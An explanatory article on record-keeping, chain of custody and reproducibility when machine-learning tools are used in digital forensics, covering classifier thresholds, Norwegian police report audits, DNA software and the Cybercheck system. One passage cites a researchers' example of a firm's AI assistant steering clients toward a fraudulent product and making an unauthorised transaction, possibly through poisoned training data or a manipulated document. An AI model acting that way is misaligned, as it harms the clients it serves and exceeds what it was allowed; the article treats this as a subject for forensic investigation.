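# Documentation, auditability and chain of custody when machine learning is used in digital investigations

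## What a chain of custody records and what a model adds

Digital forensics is the recovery and study of data from phones, computers and other devices for use in an investigation or a court case. Examiners have always needed software for this, and some of that software now contains machine learning models, which rely on patterns learned from example data instead of rules written by a programmer. Investigators use them to sort seized photographs, compare faces, enhance video, review documents and summarise the contents of phones. The older safeguards for digital evidence address the risk that someone might lose, swap or change the data on its way to court. But a model can leave the data unchanged and still produce a wrong finding, or a different finding next month, so checking its work requires further records.

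The chain of custody, the best known of the older safeguards, documents who held an item of evidence, when, and what they did to it. *Guidelines on Mobile Device Forensics*, a 2014 manual from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes it as a record of each person who handled the item, the date and time of each collection or transfer, and the purpose of each transfer.

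### One phone, from seizure to report

Suppose police seize a phone during a search. An officer photographs it, gives it an inventory number and seals it in a labelled container. The make and model are not enough to identify it, because many people own the same one. *Reliability assessment of digital forensic investigations in the Norwegian police* (Stoykova, Andersen and colleagues, 2022) therefore required the inventory number and at least one identifier unique to the device, such as a serial number or an IMEI (a handset's 15-digit number). With both on file, an outside examiner (a person independent of the original analysis, such as a defence expert) can trace data in the case back to this particular phone, although the identifiers don't prove what is on it.

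A connected phone can also change in the evidence bag. NIST warns that incoming messages may overwrite stored data and that a remote command can wipe some handsets, so officers put the phone in airplane mode, switch it off or place it in a shielded container. A fully signed custody log would not show a remote wipe, but recording when and how the officer cut the phone off from the network at least narrows the period in which one could have happened.

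Acquisition follows at the laboratory. An examiner's software reads the data from the phone, writes it to another drive and checks that the copy is identical. This produces a forensic copy, which examiners work on instead of the original, and a hash value. A hash value is a short number that a program computes from a file. In practice, it changes if any bit of the file changes. For a removable memory card, the Digital Evidence Section's *Technical Procedure for Mobile Device Extraction* (2024), a crime laboratory's working instructions, has the examiner compare the card's hash values from before and after the extraction. If they match, the extraction did not alter the card.

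A phone's clock keeps running and its software keeps writing data, so two copies made back to back will differ slightly and have different hash values, although the hashes of individual files generally stay the same, as NIST notes. The hash of a phone's copy can show whether the copy has changed since acquisition, but not whether the phone changed between the search and the laboratory.

The hash also does not cover everything in the copy. Hargreaves, Nelson and Casey (2024), in *An abstract model for digital forensic analysis tools*, point out that the usual check compares the data but not the details that imaging software stores beside it, such as the examiner's name and the time of acquisition. They add that a hash kept only inside the copy is weak protection, because someone who edits the data can compute a new hash and write it over the old one, and the altered copy will then pass its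 own check. A laboratory can keep the hash in a separate record, or it can add a digital signature, a cryptographic mark showing that the holder of a particular key approved exactly this file. An intruder without the key cannot forge a valid signature for the altered version. However, the key's holder can sign any file, so a signature does not prove that the contents are true.

In the next stage, examination, software turns the raw data into something a person can read, recovers deleted items and runs searches. The examiner should note which part of the copy each search covered and which tool, version and search terms it used, so that an outside examiner can find the same photograph at the same place in the copy. In the analysis stage, someone asks what the photograph means for the case, ideally by testing it against more than one hypothesis, and the notes should separate fact from inference.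 NIST treats examination as work for a forensic specialist, while an investigator may do the analysis. The report comes last and includes the examiner's signature, the equipment, the steps taken, the findings and the custody documents. Its supporting documentation should allow other people to re-create the whole process.

Even without machine learning, a report based on an intact copy can be wrong. Hargreaves and colleagues trace how errors spread inside ordinary forensic tools. If a tool assumes 512-byte sectors on a disk that uses 4,096-byte sectors, it can miss a whole partition (a separately organised region of the disk), and nearly every later step then omits the files in it. The hash still matches because the copy has not changed.

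### Repeating and reproducing a result

The international standard ISO/IEC 27037, *Guidelines for identification, collection, acquisition, and preservation of digital evidence* (2012), defines two terms for checking such work. Repeatability means getting the same test results in the same testing environment, with the same computer, hard drive and mode of operation. Reproducibility means getting the same results in a different environment, with another computer, drive or operator. *Repeatability Conditions*, an entry in the OSAC Lexicon, a US glossary of forensic-science terms, also requires the same laboratory, the same operator and short intervals between tests. Under either definition, a defence expert who reruns an analysis a year later on her own machine is testing reproducibility.

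ISO/IEC 27037 states that it does not cover the analysis of digital evidence, the stage that matters most here. A sister standard, ISO/IEC's *Guidelines for the analysis and interpretation of digital evidence* (2015), covers that stage and asks investigators to record enough about their analytical processes for independent scrutiny. IsecT's *ISO/IEC 27037* (2026), a commentary on the earlier standard, objects to the split, arguing that the separate forensic standards describe complementary parts of one process. The objection has some force for machine learning, because a laboratory could follow the 2012 standard fully, from seizure to storage, and still have no record of how a model produced its findings.

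### A classifier goes through the photographs

Suppose the phone holds 40,000 pictures and the police want to know which of them show firearms. To avoid looking through them all, the examiner runs an image classifier, a model that sorts pictures into categories. Its developer made it by giving a program many labelled pictures, the training data, and letting the program adjust a large set of numbers, the weights, until its outputs mostly agreed with the labels. The weights, code and settings together determine what the model will output for a given picture, and one fixed combination of the three is a model version.

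The classifier does not receive the photograph as it lies in the forensic copy. Software first prepares the input, typically by shrinking every picture to one small size, and this can matter a good deal. If a pistol is 100 pixels wide in a photograph 4,000 pixels wide, and the software shrinks the photograph to a width of 224, the pistol ends up less than six pixels wide. The model then computes a score, here between 0 and 1, and the software flags the file if the score reaches a threshold that somebody chose. In symbols, the software flags file $x$ when

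$$f_w(p(x)) \ge t,$$

where $p$ is the preparation, $f_w$ the model with weights $w$, and $t$ the threshold. The hash of the file depends on $x$ alone. Anyone can change $p$, $w$ or $t$ and the hash will match as before.

An invented example shows the effect on one photograph, a dark object on a kitchen table.

| Model version | Threshold | Score | Original hash matches | Flagged as firearm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
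| A | 0.80 | 0.83 | Yes | Yes |
| A | 0.90 | 0.83 | Yes | No |
| B | 0.80 | 0.74 | Yes | No |

Changing the threshold and changing the model version affect the list of flagged files on the phone differently. Raising the threshold can only shorten the list, and lowering it can only lengthen it, so an examiner who has the scores can work out the list for any threshold without running the model again. A new version changes the scores, so it may drop some files and add others, and the examiner can't tell which from the old scores. A newer version also isn't always better. NIST reports that updated phone-forensics tools were sometimes less capable in some respects than the versions they replaced, and advises laboratories to validate a tool again after each update. (Validation means testing a method on known data to check that it does what it is used for and to measure how often it errs.) That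 evidence concerns conventional extraction tools, but it is no safer to assume that an update only improves a classifier.

The examiner therefore needs to keep a processing record, a stored account of one use of a model that includes the input, the preparation steps, the model version, the settings, the output and any later changes by a human. Stoykova and colleagues already include much of this in their minimum records, which cover a tool's name, version, configuration and functions, the preparation of the input, and the algorithm and its known limitations. Many police files lack such entries. Recording a classifier's version needs more care, because a vendor could ship new weights inside a program whose product number stays the same. A hash of the weights file would expose the substitution, just as a hash of the photograph would expose an edit. NIST also advises examiners who use custom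 software to keep a copy of it with the output, in case someone needs to reproduce the results. For a model, that means keeping the weights, the code and the configuration.

A classifier also makes examination harder to separate from analysis. Cutting 40,000 pictures down to a few hundred is data reduction, which examiners have long done with software. But the label "firearm" is an interpretation of what a picture shows, and if it goes into the report without a person's judgement behind it, the model has done part of the analysis.

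### Altered, repeatable, correct

An outside examiner who receives the list of flagged files can ask whether anyone altered the evidence, whether the output can be reproduced, and whether the output is correct. Each question requires its own records, and a yes to one does not answer the others.

Examiners use the custody log and hash values to check whether evidence has been altered. If the hash of the copy matches one that the laboratory stored separately at acquisition, the examiner can be confident that the photographs are those the laboratory copied. She cannot determine from the match which model was used to analyze them.

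The examiner needs the model to obtain the output again. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) lists what a rerun may depend on, including the model version, the preparation of the input, the settings, the random seed (the starting number for any random choices the software makes) and updates by the provider. Getting the same output again is much easier with an image classifier whose weights are frozen than with a language model, which may word its answer differently each time. Even with the classifier, rounding differences between two processors can shift the last decimals of a score, which may change a file's classification if it is right at the threshold. Running the same weights on another computer tests reproducibility in the sense of ISO/IEC 27037. A different classifier gives a second opinion, and its disagreement alone does not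 show that the first result was irreproducible.

Even if the rerun reproduces every flag, the list may still be mostly wrong. If 200 of the 40,000 pictures show real firearms, a classifier that finds 90 per cent of them and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the rest will flag 180 pictures correctly and 398 wrongly. About seven in ten of the 578 flags are then mistakes, and a perfect rerun repeats all of them. *Establishing Confidence in Digital and Multimedia Evidence Forensic Results*, from the Scientific Working Group on Digital Evidence (SWGDE), explains that errors in digital tools are far more often systematic than random. The software gives an incorrect result whenever some condition, usually an unknown one, occurs. A classifier fits this description a little awkwardly because its mistakes look like a rate over thousands of files, but a frozen model will make the same mistake every time it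 is run on any file it gets wrong.

Agreement between different tools is better evidence, though not conclusive. Hargreaves and colleagues cite a 2019 survey in which 55 per cent of respondents regularly used more than one tool to guard against tool errors, but they warn that two tools may share a wrong assumption or even the same code. Two classifiers trained on the same mislabelled pictures would have a similar problem.

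Establishing correctness requires validation, and past testing of forensic software is only partly useful for this. NIST's *Digital Investigation Techniques* (2022), a draft review of the field's scientific basis, reported that tests of more than 250 widely used tools had found mostly minor anomalies, but acknowledged that nobody can test every combination of tool and evidence source. Many of those tools do jobs with a definite right answer, such as copying a disk. A classifier's error rate depends on the pictures, so good results on sharp catalogue photographs of guns are weak evidence of how it will perform on dim snapshots from a suspect's phone. Examiners can easily check the flagged files by opening them, but that won't catch errors among the other 39,422 pictures. The classifier in the example missed 20 firearms there, and in another case the unflagged pictures might include one that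 helps the defence.

A flag can also be correct even if nobody can reproduce it, for instance when the vendor has deleted the model but the photograph plainly shows a rifle. A classifier can correctly and repeatably flag a picture of a rifle that someone planted on the phone before the laboratory copied it. The hash still matches because the picture was planted before the first hash, so only earlier custody records or traces on the phone could reveal the planting.

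### Investigating with a model and investigating a model

The phrase "AI forensics" covers two activities, which Dehghantanha and Homayoun distinguish. In one, investigators use a model as a tool to examine evidence about something else, as with the phone. In the other, they investigate the model itself. Dehghantanha and Homayoun's running example is a financial firm's AI assistant that steers clients toward a fraudulent product and finally triggers an unauthorised transaction. Investigators must then find out whether the cause was poisoned training data, a manipulated document, a model update or something else. The subject here is the use of models as tools, but a defence expert who doubts a classifier's finding has to investigate the classifier itself, so some methods from the second activity also apply.

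One approach is to ask first what the investigator can access. Dehghantanha and Homayoun distinguish access to the weights and training data, to only the logs and configuration, and to only the inputs and outputs. They argue that confidence in the findings falls as access narrows. A defence expert who has the weights can rerun the classifier and probe it with test pictures. With only the logs, she can check that the threshold in the report was the one used, and with only the list of flagged files, she can look at the pictures.

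A laboratory that holds a model's weights can easily hash and sign them, but often it doesn't hold them. If it sends photographs from a phone to a vendor's online service, the vendor can replace the model without notice, leaving the laboratory with an exact copy of the phone's data but no copy of the model that produced the finding. Dehghantanha and Homayoun call the missing record model version attestation, a verifiable, timestamped statement of which model version and settings produced a given output. Without it, if an outside examiner sends the same photographs to the same service a year later and gets different flags, she cannot tell whether the original finding was unstable or the model has changed.

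## Documentation gaps in police reports and other forensic work

Examiners are already supposed to keep notes on their ordinary tools, and a processing record for a model would extend those notes. If the notes are sparse, a laboratory that adopts machine learning has little to build on. Researchers rarely see enough police files to judge whether they are, and Stoykova and colleagues found only two earlier quantitative studies that used police data. For their own study, they read the digital evidence reports from 21 Norwegian criminal cases and checked whether an outsider could trace and repeat each step.

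### How the Norwegian study worked

The team chose homicide and sexual assault cases with incidents between 2016 and 2019 that ended in an indictment, a trial and a verdict. They put the eligible cases in random order and worked down the list, keeping a case if the police had seized at least one computer, mobile phone or storage device. They went through 25 cases to reach their target of 21. Those 21 came from 11 of Norway's 12 police districts and contained 124 reports on 187 devices, 116 of them phones. The original plan also covered computer intrusion and similar offences, but the police had registered no seized digital items in any of the eligible cases of that kind.

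The scoring used a framework Stoykova had developed earlier, which sets minimum records at three levels. The technology level covers the tool, the method level covers the procedure, and the application level covers how examiners used both in the case. At the application level, examiners record their hypotheses, their reasons for choosing the tool and method, and their confidence in the result. *Reliability validation enabling framework (RVEF) for digital forensics in criminal investigations* (2023) later set out the framework in full and proposed that judges and defence lawyers use it to structure cross-examination.

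For the case files, the team turned the framework into six criteria:

- The mandate is the reason for the work and its scope, such as finding messages between two named people.
- The data source is the device or copy that the examiner worked on, with enough detail to identify it.
- The tool entry needs a name, a version and a specification of any hardware.
- The method entry needs the function used and, for an examination, the area of the data it covered and settings such as search terms. For an acquisition it also needs the hash value.
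- The examiner entry covers who did the work, when, in what steps, and why they chose that tool and method.
- The results entry needs the output and, for an examination, the place in the data where each finding lies and what the examiner infers from it.

A criterion scored "yes" if the reports contained every required detail, "partial" if they contained at least one, and "no" if they contained none. The team gathered details from all the reports in a case before scoring, so spreading the information over several documents did not lower a police district's score. A score of "partial" or "no" meant that an outsider could not validate or reproduce the step.

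### Results for acquisition, examination and analysis

No acquisition, examination or analysis met all six criteria. The table shows how many scored "yes" on each one.

| Criterion | Acquisitions (of 74) | Examinations (of 104) | Analyses (of 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandate | 13 | 63 | 1 |
| Data source | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Tool | 17 | 12 | 0 |
| Method | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Examiner | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Results | 2 | 25 | 0 |

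Some of the low numbers reflect a strict standard. An examiner who gave a name, a date and a full list of steps, but no reason for choosing the tool, would score only "partial". On the examiner criterion, 73 of the 74 acquisitions got that score. The strict standard does less to explain the counts of individual details. Examiners recorded a hash value for only two acquisitions. For another 21 they named the hash algorithm but left out the value, and for 50 they wrote nothing about verification. Without the value, a defence expert has nothing in the report to check the forensic copy against.

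For 42 acquisitions, the reports also contained no unique device identifier, which weakened the link to the physical device. One report described the acquisition of 16 devices with three tools without identifying which tool the examiner had used on which device. In eight cases, the only description of the tool was "special equipment".

Examination reports were more likely to state a purpose, but they contained less information about how the examiner pursued it. In 54 of the 104 examinations, the report gave no information about the tool, so a reader could not tell whether a classifier had been used, let alone which version. Thirteen reports mentioned searching without giving the type of search, the area searched or the settings, and two referred to a keyword search without listing the keywords. In 99 examinations, nobody documented a reason for the choice of tool or method.

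In all 25 examinations with fully documented results, the examiners concluded that there was nothing relevant or no data to examine. They gave the location of relevant content in the data in only one examination. In 33 others, they described or reproduced relevant content without saying where it came from. An outside examiner may then see a screenshot of a message in the report but be unable to find the message in the copy of the phone's data, or to learn whether it came from the message database or a fragment of a deleted file.

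Examiners had found potential evidence in 53 examinations, and the team expected an analysis report on the meaning and strength of each find. They located only three such reports, in two cases. One likely reason is that specialists in some cases only prepared data for an investigator to go through.

Some errors had come to light anyway. In one case, a separate report attributed a mix-up of two mobile phones to a copy-and-paste mistake. In another, the acquisition report described a device's data as encrypted, but the examination report presented data from the same device without explaining how it was decrypted. In one trial, the district court heard that the examination of a computer had been inadequate. New examinations before the appeal, with more specific instructions from the defence and the prosecution, turned up relevant data. That case suggests that vague instructions can lead to missed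 evidence as well as poor documentation.

The study's sample is small and contains only homicide and sexual assault cases, so it does not measure practice in fraud or drug cases. However, Norway's Director of Public Prosecutions tells the police to prioritise homicide and sexual assault, which makes it hard to assume that lesser cases have better files. A step missing from a report may also have been carried out. For example, an examiner may have verified a hash but recorded the value only in a log on the laboratory's own drive. Stoykova and colleagues acknowledge this, but point out that prosecution and defence received these same reports before trial. The study therefore measures what the parties could check, not how many of the findings were wrong.

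### Norway's trial of peer review

In 2022 Norwegian researchers and police began the Quality Control Project, partly in response to findings like these. Earlier research had shown that colleagues checked each other's reports sporadically and mostly for spelling and grammar. *Beyond Error Detection* (Sunde, 2025) describes how Sunde and Olav Dahl invited every digital forensic unit in the police to workshops on checking reports with a structured list of questions. Seven units then used the list on real cases for six months. A reviewer marked each item green, yellow or red, with red for a critical error, and wrote comments for the report's author. One item was whether the report described the procedure, tools and methods in enough detail for someone else to replicate the analysis.

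The units reviewed 28 reports, fewer than one per unit per month. No report was entirely green. Problems marked red included wrong conclusions, findings with no stated origin in the data, and datasets whose authenticity nobody had verified. One practitioner told Sunde that his unit had found him "generally bad" at documenting his tools and their version numbers. After some discussion, the unit agreed that every report should include this information, because a fault in a particular version may be discovered only later. Reviewers also began to change their own reports, and some used the checklist while writing.

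Some practitioners deliberately kept descriptions of tools, methods and qualifications short, partly to save space and partly because they worried about giving defence lawyers material for "noise" in court. A better template alone would therefore not close all the gaps in police reports.

Evidence that the project improved reports is limited. Sunde relied on the checklists and on interviews with 13 practitioners and seven unit leaders, and did not assess the reports herself. She held the interviews soon after the trial, so she could not tell whether the practice lasted. She had also helped design the review method, a conflict she discusses openly. Her interviews help explain why Stoykova and colleagues found so few analysis reports. Specialists told her that they now write few because general investigators do much of the analysis.

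### Peer review that stops at the report

For *Evaluating the scope of peer review in digital Forensics* (2025), Bauge, Ryser and colleagues surveyed practitioners and managers between September 2022 and June 2023, receiving 60 responses from Norway and 53 from the UK. They used the same seven-level scale of review as the Norwegian project. At levels 1 to 4 the reviewer reads only the report, checking in turn that the requested work is complete, that the language is correct, that the text makes sense and that the conclusions follow from the stated evidence. At levels 5 and 6 the reviewer returns to the data to verify some or all of the findings with a different tool or method. Level 7 is a complete new examination by someone who has not worked on the case.

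The UK and Norway differ greatly in their formal requirements and reported quality control. Among UK respondents, 92.5 per cent agreed at least partly that their unit had systematic quality control, against 22 per cent in Norway. Police laboratories in Norway need no accreditation, while the regulator's codes in England and Wales have required digital forensic laboratories to be accredited under ISO/IEC 17025 since 2017. Half of the UK managers reported that every case went through the first four levels of review, while none of the Norwegian managers did.

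Above level 4, the difference between the UK and Norway nearly disappears. Only about 10 per cent of UK respondents and 5 per cent of Norwegian respondents reported that some findings were verified against the data in most or all cases. Bauge and colleagues suggest that money is the main reason, and that competition between private laboratories in the UK may reduce checks to the required minimum. Such checks are also rare in Norway, which has almost no private market, so competition can't be the whole explanation.

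The figures on how many cases get each level of review come from only 12 managers in the UK and 10 in Norway, so "half" of the UK managers means six people. The Norwegian respondents made up about a third of the country's practitioners and managers, but the UK respondents probably made up less than 1 per cent of the profession there. Managers also tended to describe their unit's reviews more favourably than practitioners did.

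The level of review affects which problems a reviewer can find in a classifier's use. A careful reader at level 4 could notice that a report on flagged photographs omits the model version and threshold, but not that the classifier had labelled a toy as a pistol, unless the report included the picture. Verification at level 5 or 6 would catch that mistake, but it covers only reported findings. A firearm that the classifier missed would be found only at level 7, which respondents in both countries described as rare.

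Accreditation gives outside assurance of a laboratory's competence but does not eliminate errors, according to a 2020 review by Tully and colleagues, cited by Bauge and colleagues. The review covered accreditation assessments in England and Wales from 2015 to 2019 and quality problems referred to the Forensic Science Regulator from 2012 to 2019. Tully and colleagues also criticised how laboratories validated their methods. According to Stoykova and colleagues, they found that laboratories concentrated on checking tools and neglected the method as a whole, did not identify the main uncertainties, and lacked evidence that a method was repeatable even within one unit.

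### What American laboratories and their customers reported

In the United States, a task group of the Organization of Scientific Area Committees for Forensic Science (OSAC), which develops forensic standards, interviewed 17 laboratory staff and 14 users of their work, nearly all of them lawyers. All but three interviewees worked in the US. OSAC's *Report of the Digital Evidence Task Group Quality Study* (2022) describes laboratories that valued tool testing in principle but did little of it. Most of the staff thought the benefit did not justify the time. Lawyers complained that many reports were just a forensic tool's output, with no analysis. One prosecutor described colleagues who thought they had a case over abuse images when the images were only in a cache, where software stores copies automatically. The files were on the device, but nobody had explained what their location meant.

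The interviews also give a reason not to treat every missing record as a danger. All the laboratory staff believed their reports were accurate, and the task group found no inaccuracy in any specific report. Customers could name only a few misleading reports, all about locating phones from cell towers. Several interviewees thought accreditation paperwork had made reports slower to produce and harder to read, and one manager said it had no effect on quality.

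That objection is fair about readability, since a lawyer does not need a run-time log in the body of a report. A laboratory can put the log in a separate file for the other side's expert. The interviews are weaker evidence of accuracy. OSAC did not set out to test any reports, and it recruited volunteers through conferences and personal contacts. Staff praised peer review, but nobody cited a case in which it had caught anything important. There may have been little to catch, but it is equally possible that reviewers who read only the report rarely see the errors, which would fit the British and Norwegian survey.

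### DNA mixtures and the missing validation data

Concern about thin documentation extends beyond phones and computers. A 2009 study by the US National Academy of Sciences found that many forensic disciplines lacked a solid foundation, according to Press in *NIST Publishes Review of DNA Mixture Interpretation Methods*. NIST has since begun to review the disciplines one at a time. Its work on DNA mixtures is the closest parallel to machine learning, because laboratories depend on software to turn ambiguous DNA data into a number for the court.

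A DNA mixture is a sample that contains DNA from two or more people, for instance from a door handle. The software, called probabilistic genotyping software, compares two explanations of the data $E$: that a particular person contributed to the sample ($H_p$, the prosecution's hypothesis) and that the person did not ($H_d$, the defence's). Its output is the likelihood ratio

$$LR = \frac{\Pr(E \mid H_p)}{\Pr(E \mid H_d)}.$$

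A ratio of 1,000 means the data are a thousand times more probable if the person contributed than if they did not. A ratio below 1 favours the defence. No mixture has a single true ratio to check the output against, because the ratio depends on the model and on choices such as how many people the analyst assumes are in the sample.

In *DNA Mixture Interpretation*, Butler, Iyer and colleagues (2024) reviewed public evidence on how reliably laboratories interpret DNA mixtures. Their sources included 72 published studies of software used for this work, 20 summaries of laboratories' internal validation and 20 studies in which several laboratories interpreted the same material. They concluded that the public validation data lacked the detail an outsider would need to assess reliability. Some validation summaries did not state the number of samples, and many showed results only as graphs, without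 the underlying likelihood ratios. The team also looked for public documents that clearly connected a laboratory's validation results to the rules its analysts follow, and found none.

Laboratories objected that outside auditors had already reviewed their validation studies for accreditation, and several invited NIST to inspect the data privately. Butler and colleagues declined, arguing that a private inspection would only replace trust in the laboratory with trust in NIST, when the aim was to let anyone check the data. The auditors' review has some value, but the FBI's quality standards require it only once for each validation study, and a defendant's expert has no access to what the auditor saw.

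Two results in the review show how much it matters to record settings. In a recent proficiency test, participants analysed the same four-person mixture with different programs and hypotheses. They assumed between three and five contributors, and their likelihood ratios ranged from $10^2$ to $10^{28}$. In a 2024 comparison by Riman and colleagues, three laboratories analysed 265 mixture profiles with identical input files, hypotheses and assumed numbers of contributors, and more than 92 per cent of the ratios agreed to within a factor of ten. The samples differed, so comparing the two results does not isolate the effect of the settings. But an expert who reruns a mixture without knowing the original assumptions could plausibly get a very different number and would not know why.

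Butler and colleagues list 14 items that laboratories should publish for each validation sample, including the true number of contributors, whether the person compared was one of them, the likelihood ratio obtained and the program's settings. For an image classifier, the equivalent would be a table giving the true label, score, model version and threshold for each test picture. An outsider could then calculate the error rate on pictures that resemble those in the case. The NIST team also warns against applying an overall reliability figure to a particular DNA sample.

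### An undisclosed function in New York's DNA software

Published validation data help only if they describe the program the laboratory runs. New York City's Office of Chief Medical Examiner developed its own program for DNA mixtures, the Forensic Statistical Tool, in 2010. The state's forensic science commission approved it based on a validation study of 439 mixtures of known composition. The laboratory put the program into service in April 2011, took it offline almost immediately because of a problem, changed the code and brought it back in June. It did not report the change to the commission. The laboratory used the program in about 1,350 criminal investigations between 2011 and 2017.

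For more than five years, the laboratory refused defence requests to examine the code, even under a court order that would have kept it confidential. In 2016, in the federal case *U.S. v. Johnson*, Judge Valerie Caproni held that the source code was relevant, at least for a hearing on whether to admit the expert evidence. She allowed access under a protective order and lifted the order the following year, according to ABA Journal's *Federal judge releases DNA software source code*. Nathan Adams, a defence expert, carried out the first review and found a function that discarded data under certain conditions. According to *Independent Testing of Software Used in the Criminal Justice System*, the function contradicted the method the laboratory had described in testimony and in peer-reviewed publications. ProPublica, which had asked the court to lift the order, then published the code online,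 as it reported in *Federal Judge Unseals New York Crime Lab's Software for Analyzing DNA Evidence*.

The function works on loci, the places in the genome where forensic tests look for differences between people. Each variant found at a locus is an allele, and some alleles are common while others are rare. The program calculates a likelihood ratio for each of 15 loci and multiplies them:

$$LR = LR_1 \times LR_2 \times \dots \times LR_{15}.$$

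A function added to the FST software sums the population frequencies of the alleles seen in the sample at a locus. If the sum reaches 0.97 in any of four population groups, the program drops the locus for all four. Buckleton and Curran (2020) describe the same rule in *Clarification of the facts around locus dropping in the FST software*.

Dropping a locus has the same effect as setting its ratio to 1. In an invented example, fourteen loci together give a ratio of 200 and the fifteenth gives 0.004. The full result is 0.8, which slightly favours the defence. Without the fifteenth locus it is 200, which is "strong" support for the prosecution on the New York laboratory's verbal scale. The rule makes little difference for most suspects, because a sample that contains nearly all the common alleles at a locus fits almost anybody. But for the few people who carry an allele that is absent from the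 sample, that locus may be the best evidence that they did not contribute.

Matthews, Babaeianjelodar and colleagues (2019), in *The Right To Confront Your Accusers*, measured the effect by running the published program on the laboratory's own 439 validation mixtures, once with the function and once without it. The program dropped at least one locus in 104 mixtures (23.7 per cent). They then made 1,245 comparisons between the mixtures and their true contributors. The verbal label changed in 36 of these, and three true contributors moved from inclusion to exclusion. They also compared each of 40 affected mixtures with 700 people who had not contributed. Five of the 28,000 results became false inclusions when the function was on.

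Matthews and colleagues conclude that the function skewed results towards including innocent people. They base this on plots of individual ratios, but their table of verbal labels gives it little support. The table has 23 false inclusions whether the function is on or off, because about as many people left that group as entered it. Among non-contributors, more labels moved towards exclusion than towards inclusion. The version with the function switched off is also only a stand-in for the original program, whose code nobody has released. The overall effect on accuracy was therefore probably small, and its direction is uncertain.

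The effect could still decide an individual defendant's case, and defendants had no way to discover it. The program did not report when it dropped a locus, and rerunning the same version would have produced the same ratio. The laboratory's assistant director, Eugene Lien, said in a 2017 affidavit that the change had not needed the commission's approval because it did not affect the program's methodology. That is difficult to accept, because the change altered the data behind almost a quarter of the validation samples, even if most final labels stayed the same. Matthews and colleagues found no sign of a deliberate attempt to harm the defence, and regard the function as a careless fix for another fault.

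Two simple records would have exposed the problem much earlier: a line in each case's output naming any locus that the program had dropped, and a rerun of the 439 validation mixtures after the change, with the old and new ratios side by side. The rerun matters more for a classifier. An expert found the New York function in the source code, but reading the code would not help with an update that changed only a model's weights.

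### Recurring gaps

The reviews used different methods and cannot be combined into one rate, but the same omissions keep appearing:

- the tool's version, without which nobody can look up its known faults;
- the settings, from search terms to the assumed number of contributors;
- the reasons for choosing the method;
- error rates on material like that in the case;
- the link from a finding to its place in the source data.

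## Cybercheck: findings without the data behind them

Cybercheck, a system that the Canadian company Global Intelligence sold to American police, drew its findings from the internet. Its creator, Adam Mosher, testified that it processed data but did not collect it. An outside examiner can go back to a seized phone or its forensic copy when the report on it lacks detail, but nobody could go back to the data behind Cybercheck's findings. *An AI tool used in thousands of criminal cases is facing legal challenges* (NBC News, 2024) cites prosecutors' figures that nearly 300 agencies had used Cybercheck in almost 8,000 cases by 2023.

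### From an email address to a security camera

Global Intelligence said that Cybercheck used machine learning and more than 700 algorithms to search public data, including parts of the web that search engines do not index. The Ohio Court of Appeals' *State v. Black* (2024) summarises Mosher's explanation of the method to a jury in Akron, Ohio. Cybercheck first assembled a "cyber profile" from identifiers such as email addresses and social media accounts. Mosher said that smartphone apps constantly look for open wireless networks and try to connect to them. A router or wireless camera has a physical location, so if a phone carrying the profile tried to connect to one, the phone's owner was presumably nearby. Because the method did not need a phone company's subscriber records, it was supposed to work for prepaid phones too.

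Police received written reports from Cybercheck. One, quoted in the Ohio Court of Appeals' *State of Ohio v. Javion D. Rankin*, described itself as "a narrative representation of a crime", made up of events such as an email ID "hitting off" a wireless access point. It also contained accuracy and strength values.

The fullest public description of a report concerns Deshawn Coleman and Eric Farrey Jr., whom prosecutors charged with murder after a fatal robbery in Akron. It comes from a filing by their own lawyers, as NBC News reported it, so it is a partisan account. The software searched the web for 21 days, went through 1.1 petabytes (1.1 million gigabytes) of information and built a profile of each man. It then connected the profiles to the network address of a Wi-Fi security camera near the killing, within minutes of the crime. For the finding to hold, several separate links all had to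 be right, and an outside examiner would need a different record to check each one:

| Link | Record needed to check it |
|---|---|
| The accounts belong to the suspect | Saved copies of the pages, with their addresses and the time of capture |
| The accounts were in use on a particular device | The data that tied the accounts to the device |
| The device tried to connect to the camera | The original log entry, with its source and time zone |
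| The camera was at the scene that day | The source of its network address and proof of its location |

The defence had none of these. Its forensic experts could not find the social media accounts named in the report. They could not tell how the software had verified an email address that it attributed to both defendants, or where it had found the camera's network address. The third link is the hardest to understand because a failed attempt to join a network, if it leaves any trace, normally leaves it in the router or camera itself, and few owners publish those logs. Cybercheck may have found another source, but only a saved log entry could have shown whether it had.

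### Two reports on Phillip Mendoza

On 2 August 2020 someone shot three people in Akron. Cybercheck placed a suspect, Phillip Mendoza, at the scene on 20 August, eighteen days after the shooting, with a stated accuracy of 93.13 per cent. AI Incident Database's *Incident 823*, a summary of press coverage that includes a 2024 investigation by WIRED, records that a corrected report later gave the right date but was otherwise identical to the first.

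The two documents fit three explanations. The different dates could be a typing error, which is plausible because a stray zero turns 2 August into 20 August. Mendoza's phone could also have been there on both days, or someone could have changed the date to fit the shooting without any data to support it. Records from the search would show which explanation is correct.

| Explanation | Saved source data | Processing record |
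|---|---|---|
| Typing error in the first report | A connection on 2 August | One result for 2 August, with the wrong date entered in the report |
| Mendoza was there on both dates | Separate connections on 2 and 20 August | A separate result for each date |
| Someone changed the date to fit the crime | No connection on 2 August | An edited date with no result behind it |

The repeated percentage is weak evidence. If Cybercheck calculated accuracy from the connections themselves, two different days would be unlikely to give exactly 93.13 per cent, so the repetition would count against the second explanation. If it calculated accuracy from the profile alone, the number would be the same for any date. Without the formula, nobody outside the company can judge how much the repetition matters.

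Ordinary custody records would not have helped, because even if the police had hashed both reports on arrival, signed for them and stored them perfectly, an examiner would still have had two authentic documents with conflicting dates. Prosecutors eventually withdrew the Cybercheck evidence. Mendoza pleaded guilty and was sentenced to 15 to 20.5 years, but his plea does not establish whether his phone was near a particular router.

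### Percentages without a test

A figure such as 93.13 per cent looks like the result of a measurement. If it were the share of correct answers in a test, the smallest test that could produce it, after rounding, would have 122 correct answers in 131 trials. The two decimals would mean little in a test that small, because the usual 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 87 to 96 per cent. An outsider would also want to know how the testers established where people had really been, and whether those people resembled the suspects in criminal cases.

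The percentage might instead have been a score for one particular finding. In that case it matters which link it described. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the first three links in the Coleman and Farrey report each had a 93.13 per cent chance of being right, independently of the others, and that the camera's location was certain. The chance that all three were right would be

$$0.9313^3 \approx 0.81,$$

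so the chance that at least one was wrong would be nearly one in five. If the percentage already covered the whole chain, no such reduction would apply. A juror who hears only "93.13 per cent accurate" cannot know which reading is correct, and neither reading gives the probability that the suspect fired the gun.

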